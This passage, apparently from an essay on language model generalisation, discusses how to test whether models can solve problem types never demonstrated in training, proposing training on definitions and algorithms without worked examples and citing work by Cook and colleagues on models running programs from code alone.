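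The first result would be the worst for the closure claim, but its defenders could reply that mathematical text contains worked solutions as well as descriptions of methods, so the full model might have succeeded by adapting demonstrations. To test this, researchers would need another model trained on the definitions, rules and algorithms but none of the worked examples. Cook and colleagues found that models that had practised running some programs could run other simple programs after seeing only their code. If a model could also use descriptions alone to solve a kind of problem it had never seen demonstrated, it would be very hard to argue that its training examples had limited what it could solve.
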